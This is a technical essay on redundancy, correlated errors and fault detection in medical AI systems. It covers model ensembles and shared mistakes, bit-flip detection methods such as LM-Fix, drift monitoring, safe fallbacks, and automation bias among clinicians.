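Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained how programs can fail on the same cases even if their programmers never communicate. They imagined choosing versions at random from all the versions programmers might write for a task. The probability that a randomly chosen version fails on case x, written t(x), is high for difficult cases and low for easy ones.

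For a given case, two versions chosen separately both fail with probability t(x)². Averaging over all cases gives

P(both fail) = E[t²] = E[t]² + Var(t).

E[t] is the average probability of failure, and Var(t), the variance, measures how much difficulty differs from case to case. If the versions failed independently, the probability of two failing on the same case would be E[t]², without the variance term. That happens only if every case is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee considered this unlikely in most applications, and some patients are clearly harder to diagnose than others.

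The next table applies the model to a yes-or-no diagnosis. In every row, the average diagnostic model is wrong on 5% of cases. The rows differ in how many cases are hard, and the models make mistakes only on those cases.

| Share of cases that are hard | Chance that a model is wrong on a hard case | Two models both wrong | Vote of three wrong | Vote of very many wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.05 | 0.25% | 0.7% | 0% |
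| 20% | 0.25 | 1.25% | 3.1% | 0% |
| 10% | 0.50 | 2.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 6.25% | 0.80 | 4.0% | 5.6% | 6.25% |
| 5% | 1.00 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

The first row is the case of independent errors from the last section, where a vote of three works well. If the mistakes fall on a tenth of the cases and each model has a 50% chance of being wrong on each of them, the vote is wrong on 5% of all cases, the same as a single model. Voting increases errors if most models misjudge the hard cases, because they outvote the few that get them right. In the last row, the models behave like identical copies.

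The last column follows from a general rule that *Odds Law* (2026) states for any shared cause of error. As the number of voters grows, the probability of a wrong majority approaches the share of cases on which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. On cases where the chance is exactly even, as in the third row, the majority is wrong half the time, however many models vote. *Odds Law* also converts correlated voters into an equivalent number of independent ones, based on how much the vote share fluctuates. The correlation between the models' errors in the third row is about 0.47, so a thousand of them would be equivalent to only about two independent voters.

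Eckhardt and Lee used a hypothetical example in which a single version fails in 2 of 10,000 cases and few cases cause more than a small share of versions to fail. Using five versions reduced the failure rate about 100-fold, but a calculation that assumed the versions fail independently gave a reduction of more than 100,000-fold. They had no measurements of how difficulty varies in real programs, so the example shows how large the error from assuming independence could be but is not a prediction.

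A hospital can check how often its own models are wrong on the same cases by running two of them on, for example, 3,000 past cases with known diagnoses. Suppose each model is wrong on 5% of cases. If their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about 7 or 8 cases, whereas the third row of the table implies about 75. This difference is easy to detect because wrong diagnoses are far more common than failures of aircraft software.

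### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that all versions come from the same population, so the same cases are hard for all of them. Littlewood and Miller extended it to versions that developers produce by deliberately different methods. If t₁(x) and t₂(x) are the failure probabilities under the two methods, then

P(both fail) = E[t₁t₂] = E[t₁] × E[t₂] + Cov(t₁, t₂).

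The covariance, Cov, is positive if the two methods tend to have trouble with the same cases. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, if cases that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. Two systems could then fail together less often than if they failed independently.

Suppose an imaging model is wrong half the time on the tenth of patients whose scans are blurred, and a model that reads blood tests is wrong half the time on a different tenth, who take a drug that distorts the results. Each is wrong on 5% of patients, but never on the same patient. They disagree on 10% of patients, and someone has to settle those cases, but they are right whenever they agree. A second imaging model of equal accuracy might offer much less protection, because blurred scans could mislead it too.

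Diversity can also shrink as the individual systems improve. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off in debugging, where tests make each version more reliable but may leave the versions more alike. If several developers correct their models against the same set of X-rays, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that this set cannot reveal.

Ron and colleagues tested whether superficial differences are enough. They repeated the anti-missile experiment, replacing the students with AI coding agents, which are programs that write software from written instructions. They combined five agent systems, 23 language models and three programming languages to produce 69 versions, of which 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. In a million cases, two or more versions failed together 429 times, when 115 would be expected if they failed independently.

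Changing the programming language or the agent did little to prevent shared failures. In 146 pairs of versions written in different languages, both versions failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same cases. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle around three points. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger than necessary.

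Voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million cases. Most of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures, not far above the 131 for voting. Voting therefore protected well against a single poor program but much less against a mistake that many programs shared.

### Shared mistakes among language models

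Language models from competing companies may be less diverse than they seem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On the other, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

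The 60% is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, while Eckhardt and Lee's formula covers how often both are wrong. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, only the formula matters. With four options, both matter, because two wrong models can outvote a right one only if they pick the same option. Some of the measured agreement may also come from mistakes in the answer key, because good models would agree on a correct answer that the key marks as wrong.

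Kim and colleagues found that models shared more of their mistakes when they came from the same company, had the same basic architecture, or were more accurate. On the leaderboard with 71 models, a model whose accuracy was one standard deviation higher agreed with others on wrong answers about 5 percentage points more often, while models from the same company agreed 2 points more often. The models that a hospital would most want on a medical panel are therefore also the most likely to make the same mistakes.

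*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for language models that judge the answers of other models. Errors were about as correlated between judges from different providers as between judges from the same one. The paper names shared training data, similar methods of refining models after initial training, and common blind spots as possible reasons. For example, if most web pages about a drug repeat an outdated dose, models from several companies may all have learned it and would then give the same outdated advice.

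In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model reached 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the votes gave no way to tell which one. These results are from law and may not carry over to medicine, and a majority vote can do worse than the best model simply because it counts weak and strong models equally. Even so, a vote of 15 reasonably accurate models with independent errors would have come close to 100%.

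How much voting appears to help also depends on what the vote is compared with. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) points out that many reported gains come from sampling one model repeatedly and comparing the result with that model's single answers. A hospital considering a panel of several models needs to know whether the panel does better than the best single model it could use.

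### Panels of models on medical cases

The largest test in medicine, *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025), was more favorable to panels. It used 2,133 written case descriptions from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors solve teaching cases. Five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each listed their five most likely diagnoses for every case. The platform supplied 40,762 lists from physicians. An earlier paper, *Combining Insights From Multiple Large Language Models Improves Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), combined models' answers to 200 cases from the same platform.

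To combine the lists, Zöller and colleagues first translated each free-text diagnosis into a code from a standard medical vocabulary, so that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" counted as the same answer. They gave a diagnosis one point for first place on a list, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. They then multiplied these points by a weight based on the accuracy of the list's source on a separate set of cases.

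Suppose two models put pneumonia first and a blood clot in the lung second, while a doctor puts the clot first and does not list pneumonia. With equal weights, each diagnosis gets two points. If the doctor's weight is 0.8, pneumonia leads 2 to 1.8. A physician who reads the combined list will still see the clot in second place and can order a scan, whereas a simple majority vote would have shown only pneumonia.

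The panel of five models included the right diagnosis among its top five more often than any one model alone. Its first diagnosis was right more often than that of four of the models and about as often as that of the best. The panel also outperformed 85% of the physicians on the cases that each physician had solved. Combining models therefore improved the list of possible diagnoses but did little for a user who wanted a single answer.

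### Adding people to the panel

Physicians and models complemented each other better than models complemented other models. Depending on the model, the right diagnosis was missing from its list in 34% to 54% of cases. An individual physician had listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases, most often in first place. The physician's list therefore included a correct diagnosis that the model's list lacked in at least 10% of all cases. Physicians missed the diagnosis in 49% of cases, and the models listed it in 31% to 51% of those.

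Adding even one physician improved the results of a single model and of the five-model panel, although four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, a person's method of reaching a diagnosis differs more from a language model's than two language models' methods differ from each other. However, these models date from 2024 or earlier, and better models leave fewer mistakes for a doctor to correct. The cases were also tidy written summaries, whereas a doctor in a busy clinic has to find the relevant facts before making a diagnosis.

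People share mistakes too, which limits the benefit of combining their diagnoses. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), participants who diagnosed cancer without AI were right 67.8% of the time. Majority votes among them were right 70.5% of the time, but would have reached 75.6% if their mistakes had been independent. Participants who had AI assistance while diagnosing were more accurate, and their mistakes overlapped less, so voting helped them more. This happened even though people who follow the same AI could all repeat its mistakes, and it may not hold for an AI that is less accurate or that people follow more closely.

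A panel does not need to consult every member on every case. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, propose that a person and an AI system judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer. For a yes-or-no question, this gives the same result as a vote among all three but takes less of the second person's time. If each person is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the final answer is right in

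(0.8 × 0.9) + (0.8 × 0.1 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8) = 92.8%

of cases, and 26% of cases need the second person.

Berger and colleagues tried the method on ten existing sets of judgments, four of them medical (two on skin cancer and two on lesions seen during colonoscopy). It was right 4.45 percentage points more often than people who saw the AI's advice before deciding. The figure comes from recombining past judgments, and no clinic has yet shown the same gain with real patients. The second person had to decide in 22% to 49% of cases, which could be expensive if that person is a senior specialist.

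The gain depends on the AI usually being right, as it was in 77% of cases. When it was wrong, the new method did about 12 points worse than people with AI advice. This may be because the second person was worse at spotting the AI's mistakes than the first person's. The second person sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and the first person was wrong, but chose the right answer only 47% of the time when the AI was wrong and the first person was right. If people's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, these two figures would be much closer. Cases that mislead an AI seem to be hard for people as well, as Eckhardt and Lee's model would predict.

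### One model asked many times

Researchers call the repeated sampling described in the last section self-consistency. One model answers the same question several times, and the most common answer becomes the final one. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) states that, with enough samples, accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most likely answer is correct.

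The table shows an invented model on 100 questions with two possible answers each.

| How often the model gives the right answer | Number of questions | Right with one reply | Right with a vote of three | Right with a vote of very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of replies | 60 | 54 | 58.3 | 60 |
| 60% of replies | 25 | 15 | 16.2 | 25 |
| 20% of replies | 15 | 3 | 1.6 | 0 |
| All questions | 100 | 72 | 76.1 | 85 |

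Repeated sampling averages out random variation between replies, but it also makes the model's habitual mistakes more consistent. Although the overall score rises from 72 to 85, patients who ask one of the 15 questions the model still gets wrong lose the one-in-five chance they had of good advice. More samples cannot help them, but a model that makes different mistakes might.

Voting can tolerate lower accuracy when a question has many possible answers. The right diagnosis could win with only 30% of a model's replies if the other replies were spread across a dozen different diseases. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* makes this point about open-ended reasoning, where there are many ways to go wrong. Having many possible answers would not help with a disease that closely resembles a more common one, because most of the wrong replies would then name the more common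 disease.

Agreement between a model's replies can also give false reassurance. If a model recommends rest in 90% of its replies to patients with a rare emergency, five replies to the same patient will all recommend rest 59% of the time.

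## Detecting a malfunction and falling back safely

An operator can look for malfunctions by comparing the system's answers with the diagnoses that doctors later confirm. This reveals large changes in accuracy, whatever the cause, but rare faults hardly affect overall accuracy because ordinary wrong answers are much more common. The operator can also check whether the machine produced the output that its program prescribes for a given input, even if that output is medically wrong.

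### How many cases each method needs

Suppose a model is normally wrong on 5% of cases. To test whether that rate has risen, the operator needs labelled cases, meaning cases with a known diagnosis. If p₀ is the normal rate and p₁ the new one, the required number is about

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]².

The 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. If the rate doubles to 10%, about 150 labelled cases are enough.

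Suppose a fault spoils one answer in 1,000. As in the voting example, this raises the error rate only from 5% to 5.095%, and by the formula, detecting that rise takes about 330,000 labelled cases. The operator could instead replay every question on a second deterministic copy, which always gives the same output for the same input. The two outputs would differ about once in 1,000 questions, so the operator would have an 80% chance of seeing at least one mismatch within 1,600 questions, without needing to know any of the correct diagnoses.

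Detecting a fault that is ten times rarer requires ten times as many replays but 100 times as many labelled cases. If a fault spoils one answer in 10 million, the operator needs about 16 million replays or 33 trillion labelled cases, which is roughly 4,000 cases for every person alive.

Labels also take time to arrive. Suppose detector A's sensitivity fell overnight from 90% to 80%. By the same formula, a hospital would need about 70 patients with tumours to notice the drop, which would take 14 months at 60 such patients a year. But replay would never reveal this decline, because both copies of A would miss the same tumours.

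### Reference cases and replay

A reference case is a stored input paired with the output that a correctly working copy of the system gave for it. The operator runs a set of these cases through the live system at regular intervals and after every update, and checks that the new scores match the stored ones to every digit. If an X-ray's score changes from 0.81 to 0.80, this check reveals the fault even though the score is still high enough to trigger an alert.

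The stored output does not have to be the right diagnosis. A scan in which A misses a faint tumour still works as a reference case, because if A found that tumour after months of missing it, something in the system would have changed.

Developers of conventional programs can test them against the right answer. *Translation of evidence into kidney transplant clinical practice* describes a rule-based program that warns doctors about interactions between drugs and laboratory results. In the first tests on fictitious and real patients, its sensitivity was 76% and its specificity 96%, and both rose to 100% after the developers fixed several bugs. Written rules specified what the program should do for each patient, so a miss pointed to something the developers could correct. With a trained model, some misses would come from bugs and others from performance limitations. Developers can avoid this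 problem by comparing the model's output with a stored reference output, but the comparison will not detect a bug that was already present when they recorded the reference.

Reference cases work best against faults that persist, such as a wrong weight or a bug in an update. If a worn chip gets one calculation in 1,000 wrong, running one reference case an hour has only a 2.4% chance of exposing the fault on a given day. Some chips also make errors only on certain numbers, which the reference cases may not contain.

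Replay makes the same comparison with patients' real questions. If a service that answers 10,000 questions an hour replays 1% of them on another server, it makes 100 comparisons an hour. A fault that corrupts one answer in 1,000 would then cause a mismatch about every ten hours. Replay would add about 1% to the computing. By the time a mismatch appears, the patient has usually read the corrupted answer. Replaying every question before sending the answer would protect that patient but double the computing. Replay also misses software bugs that make both servers give the same wrong output.

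### Checks inside the calculation

An operator can compute a checksum of the weights when the server loads them and recompute it at intervals to detect changes. A cryptographic hash is a checksum designed to change completely when any bit changes, so it will almost certainly reveal even a flip in the lowest bit of one weight. A simpler method uses parity. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) describes an earlier scheme for image models that uses the lowest bit of each weight as a parity bit, set so that the weight contains an even number of ones. If one bit flips, the number becomes odd and the program replaces the weight with zero. The check misses two flips in the same weight because the number stays even.

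Sound weights do not guarantee a sound calculation, so a program can also check its matrix multiplications. Suppose one matrix has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the other has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), and its columns add up to 62 and 72. The program can also get these sums by adding up the columns of the first matrix, which gives (4, 6), and multiplying that single row by the second matrix:

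4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 and 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72.

If a worn circuit returns 51 instead of 50, the second column adds up to 73 instead of 72, and the program must repeat the multiplication. For two matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the product takes a billion multiplications and the check only a million more. The program has to tolerate small differences from rounding, so it will miss small errors. It will also miss a wrong weight unless it added up the columns and stored the sums while the weights were still correct.

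Range checks are a cruder method, in which the operator records the largest values each layer produces on ordinary cases and has the program stop if a value goes far beyond them. This easily catches a weight that jumped from 0.5 to 1.7 × 10^38, but not one that changed from 0.5 to −0.5. A tight limit also causes false alarms for unusual patients, who may need an answer most.

None of these checks helps if the input was damaged before it reached the model. For detector B, a program can compare the number of slices received with the number the scanner recorded. Similar checks can reject a glucose value that has no unit, or warn that a patient's record is too long to read in full. Damaged data that look complete and plausible will still pass.

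### LM-Fix and BitFlipScope

*LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) turns the reference case into a routine check for language models. After the model has written a reply, but before the user receives it, the program gives the model a fixed test text and has it generate one token. It then compares the numbers in the final layer with stored ones and treats any difference as a sign of corruption.

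To measure the detection rate, Tahmasivand and colleagues flipped single random bits 500,000 times in each of ten models with 1 billion to 30 billion weights.

| Length of the test text | Single flips detected, range over ten models | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 8% to 48% | 0.3% to 0.7% |
| 40 tokens | 81% to 99.6% | 0.6% to 1.5% |
| 200 tokens | 91.1% to 99.8% | 1.0% to 7.7% |
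| 1,000 tokens | 96.8% to 99.9% | 3.5% to 28.9% |

Tahmasivand and colleagues recommend 200 tokens and claim a detection rate of more than 94%, although five of the ten models fell slightly short of that. They measured the extra time against replies of up to 200 tokens. If a chatbot answered only "emergency" or "stay at home", the check would increase the response time by a much larger proportion.

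The flips that LM-Fix missed were mostly in the lowest bits of the weights. They did not meaningfully change how well the models predicted text, and Tahmasivand and colleagues call them safe. That description is fair for the average question, but a tiny change can still matter to a patient whose score is almost exactly on a threshold. Karamat and colleagues add that one fixed text may not exercise every part of a model.

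Timing is a more serious limitation. LM-Fix runs its test after the reply, so a circuit that multiplied wrongly for an instant while the model was writing may well work properly during the test. Tahmasivand and colleagues say the method covers faults in arithmetic as well as in memory, but it therefore suits wrong weights, which stay wrong until repaired, much better than momentary miscalculations.

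When the check fails, LM-Fix clears the server's cache (a small, fast memory for recently used data) and tests again. If the check fails again, LM-Fix finds the damaged layer, narrows the search to rows and columns of weights, and recalculates the original values from spare data that take up 1.9% to 5% of the model's memory. Tahmasivand and colleagues found that this repair was more than 100 times as fast as reloading the whole model. The program then answers the user's question again, and alerts an administrator if the fault keeps returning.

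BitFlipScope is a program for locating damage in a model that someone already suspects is damaged. If the operator has a clean copy, it runs both models on the same text and looks for the block of layers where their internal values begin to diverge. It then compares hashes to find the damaged group of weights. In the tests, replacing those weights restored full accuracy every time.

If there is no clean copy of the model, the program slightly strengthens and weakens each block's contribution and measures how much the model's prediction error changes. The change is unusually large for a damaged block. Karamat and colleagues damaged four blocks in each of two Llama models, one at a time, and the method identified all eight. It needed up to 256 passes through the smaller model's blocks, each on a batch of test questions with known answers. Switching off the damaged block raised that model's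 accuracy from 3.2% to 51%, compared with 61% before the damage.

Eight successes are a small sample, and Karamat and colleagues chose bits whose corruption would do great harm. A random flip that ruined only a few answers would be much harder to detect. The partial repair might keep a chatbot running, but a model that has lost ten percentage points of accuracy is hardly fit to give medical advice. An operator who can reload the weights from a verified file should do that instead.

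### When the patients change and the program does not

Many hospitals can monitor only a system's outputs, and the simplest output to monitor is the number of alerts. *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm* describes a shingles vaccination alert with daily logs and weekly reports, which let staff investigate when the number of alerts departs from its usual pattern. *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records* cites a comparison of six statistical methods, all of which found the known malfunctions in four decision-support systems. But new malfunctions are harder to find than known ones. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?* quotes a 2016 analysis in which Wright and others concluded that existing testing and monitoring were inadequate to catch such malfunctions before they reached users.

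A jump in alerts can have causes other than a malfunction. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, the share of patients who set off a sepsis alert each day rose from 9% to 21% around the arrival of COVID-19. The number of alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The remaining patients were probably sicker on average, so a program working as designed could have sent more alerts.

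Drift is a change in performance caused by changes in patients or medical practice. It is not a malfunction in the sense used here, but usage varies. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* calls any undesired output of an alert a malfunction and includes changed clinical recommendations among the causes.

*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examines drift in a score that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to rank more than 5 million people by their risk of hospitalization or death within 90 days. Kolla and colleagues recalculated the score for each year from 2016 to 2020 with the original formula, so changes to the program can't explain the drift. Among the tenth of patients with the highest scores, the share who were hospitalized or died fell from 18.3%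 to 14.3%. Overall accuracy was 89.9% in both 2016 and 2020, so an operator who monitored only accuracy would have missed the drift.

The main reason is simple arithmetic. The system always flags about a tenth of patients, but the share of all patients who went into hospital or died fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. If the score had kept finding 48% of them, the share among flagged patients would have been

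0.48 × 0.030 / 0.10 = 14.4%.

Nearly all of the decline therefore came from fewer hospital admissions and deaths, not from a worse ranking of patients. Kolla and colleagues found no significant drift between the 2016 and 2018 scores. The share among flagged patients then fell to 15.7% for the 2019 scores and 14.3% for the 2020 scores, so only 1.4 points of the 4-point drop occurred in the period they used to measure the pandemic's effect.

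Drift can also cause a model to miss diagnoses. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* considers 100 intensive-care patients, 11 of whom have sepsis. A model built on data from 2008–2010 would miss one more of the 11 and raise seven more false alarms in 2017–2019 than in 2008–2010.

Operators can look for changes in the input without waiting for diagnoses. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, tested three methods on 130,486 retinal images by simulating changes in the mix of patients and images. In the most successful method, a second model learns to tell new images from old ones. If it does better than chance on images it has not seen, the two groups must differ. With 500 images for training and 500 for testing, the method always detected a shift to lower-quality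 images or to patients with other eye diseases. Even with 30,000 training images, it detected a shift to all-female patients only 79% of the time.

Koch and colleagues acknowledge that a shift doesn't always make a system worse. Their diagnostic model had the same sensitivity, 66%, for women and men, so an alarm about a shift toward women would have been correct but unimportant. For patients with other eye diseases, the model's accuracy was lower but its sensitivity was higher, 82% instead of 58%. Koch and colleagues set the false-alarm rate at 5% per test, so a hospital that tested every week would have two or three false alarms a year.

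It can be hard to predict which changes will set off an alarm. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* reports that a monitoring program detected no shift when two hospitals replaced their troponin test, which measures heart damage, with a more sensitive one. The program did detect shifts at another hospital when the number of certain blood tests changed.

A damaged input can also look like a shift. If new camera software compresses retinal images too much, Koch and colleagues' method may raise an alarm just as it would for a new group of patients. Other tests can help distinguish the causes.

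| Cause of a wrong answer | Do old reference cases give their stored outputs? | Does a replay on another server match? | Does the input match the original record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary limit of the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Momentary fault in one calculation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Wrong weight on one server | Usually not | Usually not | Yes |
| New bug on every server | Often not | Usually | Yes |
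| Slice or unit lost on the way to the model | Yes | Yes, if the replay uses the damaged input | No |
| Drift | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A wrong answer caused by drift looks the same as an ordinary wrong answer, because the program ran as designed in both cases. Only labelled outcomes from many patients can show whether the rate of wrong answers has changed.

### Rerun, roll back, abstain or stop

Most alarms may be false. If a range check wrongly stops one calculation in 10,000 and real faults affect one in 10 million, there will be about 1,000 false alarms for every fault. Shutting the service down each time would do more harm than the faults. The first response should therefore be to rerun the case, preferably on another server, because this disrupts the service least.

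Avižienis and colleagues also use reruns for diagnosis. If the error recurs, the fault is not intermittent, and the operator has to isolate or replace a component. If the rerun succeeds, the patient's result can be used, but the first server may still be faulty, since a worn chip may err only occasionally. The operator should count the reruns for each server and withdraw any server with too many.

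If rerunning does not help, the operator can roll back. This can mean returning the program to a saved state from before the error, for example by reloading the weights, or returning to an older software version, as Anthropic did for several models after its compiler bug. An older version brings back its own bugs, so the operator should run the reference cases on it first.

The operator can also switch to a simpler system, which Avižienis and colleagues would call a degraded mode, or have the system abstain, telling the user that it will not give an answer in this case. The last resort is to stop the service for everyone. Sebin and Karaman Sebin recommend that hospitals decide in advance what will trigger each step and how staff will work while the system is down. They offer no universal limits because the acceptable error rate depends on the use, the staff and the alternatives. Nobody has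 yet tested their scheme in practice. Some malfunctions will also have to be reported to the regulator.

Rerunning and rolling back don't help against drift, because an older version is no better suited to the new patients. Kolla and colleagues suggest recalibration, which adjusts the final probabilities, for small and frequent shifts, and retraining for large and lasting ones. Recalibration would not have helped with the veterans' score, because it usually leaves the ranking of patients unchanged, so the same tenth of patients would still have been flagged.

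### When a silent alarm is dangerous

Avižienis and colleagues call a failure *signalled* if the system detects it and warns the user, and *unsignalled* if it does not. A *fail-silent* system fails, to an acceptable extent, only by giving no output. A *fail-safe* system has, to an acceptable extent, only minor failures, whose harm is comparable to the benefit of correct service.

A program can safely go silent if a radiologist reads every X-ray promptly and uses the program only as a second opinion, but silence is dangerous if people rely on the program to alert them. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine malfunctions of medication alerts, some of which left staff without an alert they should have received. Doctors are unlikely to notice a missing alert, though they can complain about a needless one.

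*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* tested a model on 31,951 hospital stays, 3.3% of which involved sepsis. The model had a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6%, so for every 1,000 stays it would send about 20 correct alerts and 120 false ones, and none for the other 860. A crashed program would also send no alerts, so the screen would look the same as it does for most patients on a normal day.

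A hospital with 40 admissions a day would expect between five and six alerts daily. If alerts arrived independently and at a steady rate, 12 hours would pass without one by chance about 6% of the time, and a whole day 0.4% of the time. Staff who waited a day to be sure of a malfunction would lose 0.8 correct alerts on average. A day is too long to wait, because 72% of the sepsis cases in the evaluation began within 12 hours of admission.

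A better design has the program send a signal every minute and the ward's screen display "sepsis monitoring is not working" when the signal stops. The timer that checks for the signal has to run on the screen's own computer, so that it keeps running if the program crashes. The signal should also include the time of the latest laboratory result. Otherwise a program that had stopped receiving data would still appear to be working. The screen needs a separate message for patients the program could not assess, so that nobody mistakes a missing result for a low risk.

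Raising an alert for every patient during a crash would not be safe either. Only 33 of every 1,000 alerts would be correct, and nurses would soon ignore them. Patients can still get worse during the crash, so the hospital needs a substitute, such as a simple score that nurses calculate from pulse, temperature and breathing rate. The score may miss more cases than the model, but it does not depend on the same server.

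Suppose a man with crushing chest pain asks a consumer chatbot what to do, and a check finds an internal error. The chatbot should first rerun the question on another server, which takes seconds. If that fails too, it could show a fixed message, written in advance by people, saying that it cannot answer and that anyone with chest pain, trouble breathing or sudden weakness should call an ambulance. This would be a signalled failure with a simple fallback. The chatbot should not show him a blank screen or only tell him to try again later, because he may wait. The message should come from a separate program so that it still works when the model does not.

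Chatbots usually display each word as the model produces it. If a check such as LM-Fix runs only after the last word, the man may already have read "rest for an hour". Holding back the whole reply until the check finishes would prevent this but make every user wait. A compromise is to hold back replies only when the question mentions symptoms that could signal an emergency.

Sometimes the operator discovers a fault only the next day, for example that one server used a wrong weight for six hours. If the operator stored the questions and settings, it can replay that server's conversations on a working machine and find those in which the advice changes. It could then send corrections to the affected users, starting with anyone who was advised to stay at home but whose advice in the replay is to seek help. A service that deletes conversations immediately, or does not know who its users are, protects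 their privacy but cannot warn them.

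## Clinicians and patients as a check on the output

In most uses of medical AI, a person reads the output and decides what to do with it. That person also serves as a redundant channel that works very differently from the machine. A radiologist who finds a tumour that the program missed corrects the error whatever its cause, which no checksum or replay can do. But this check works only if the person's judgement is reasonably independent of the output, and trials suggest that it often isn't.

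### What the reader needs

Whoever checks the output needs information that did not come through the system. If detector B loses the slice that shows a tumour, a radiologist who opens the original scan can still see the tumour. Even a skilled radiologist will miss it if the screen shows only the slices that B received.

Forming a view before seeing the AI's advice also helps. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) describes a conceptual ideal in which a doctor does this, treats the output as one piece of evidence and looks into any disagreement. Nobody has shown that working this way improves patients' outcomes. In the method of Berger and colleagues, a person and an AI system judge a case separately, so the procedure ensures that the person forms a view before seeing the output.

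The time it takes to check a program's advice depends on the form of the advice. A radiologist can look at a spot that a program marks on a mammogram, but checking a diagnosis proposed by a chatbot takes much the same reasoning as reaching one unaided. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify.

Finally, the reader needs the authority to overrule the system. Sánchez points out that the law makes this uncomfortable, because a doctor may be liable for misdiagnosis after following wrong advice, or for ignoring available information after rejecting correct advice.

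A reader who meets these conditions should be better at catching momentary faults than a model's ordinary mistakes. A flipped bit is as likely to corrupt the score for an obvious tumour as for a faint one, and a radiologist would usually find the obvious one anyway. A model's own mistakes tend to fall on difficult cases, which people also get wrong. This is an inference from how faults arise, not a measured result.

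### When the reader's mistakes follow the system's

Suppose a radiologist reads every scan alongside detector A, which misses 100 of 1,000 tumours, and the hospital calls a patient back if either of them finds something. The share of tumours that both miss is

s × r,

where s is the share that A misses and r is the share of those that the radiologist also misses. Someone who normally misses 20% of tumours, and whose mistakes have nothing to do with A's, would leave 20 of the 1,000 undetected. The protection shrinks as r rises.

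| Share of A's missed tumours that the radiologist also misses | Tumours missed by both, out of 1,000 | Reduction compared with A alone |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 5-fold |
| 29% | 29 | 3.4-fold |
| 61% | 61 | 1.6-fold |
| 100% | 100 | None |

The two middle rows use figures from an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% unaided and 39% with the prompts. The study was small and its test set contained an unusually large number of AI errors, so the size of the drop may not carry over to routine work. The direction still matters for any program meant to raise alerts, because the readers seem to have treated the absence of a mark as a sign that nothing was there.

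Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to trust automated advice too much. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting mistakes into omission errors, in which someone fails to act because no prompt came, and commission errors, in which someone follows wrong advice despite having evidence against it.

An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, also in Sánchez's review, shows how susceptible radiologists can be to commission errors. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Real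 systems are wrong far less often than these suggestions were, and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings, so the figures don't measure how often radiologists are misled in practice.

Allowing clinicians to overrule a system can also lead to missed diagnoses. If the radiologist in the example wrongly dismissed 5% of A's 900 correct alerts, another 45 tumours would go undetected. Added to the 61 in the table's third row, that makes 106, slightly more than A would miss alone. The count leaves out the main benefit of letting the radiologist overrule A, which is dismissing false alarms, because the example assumes A raises none.

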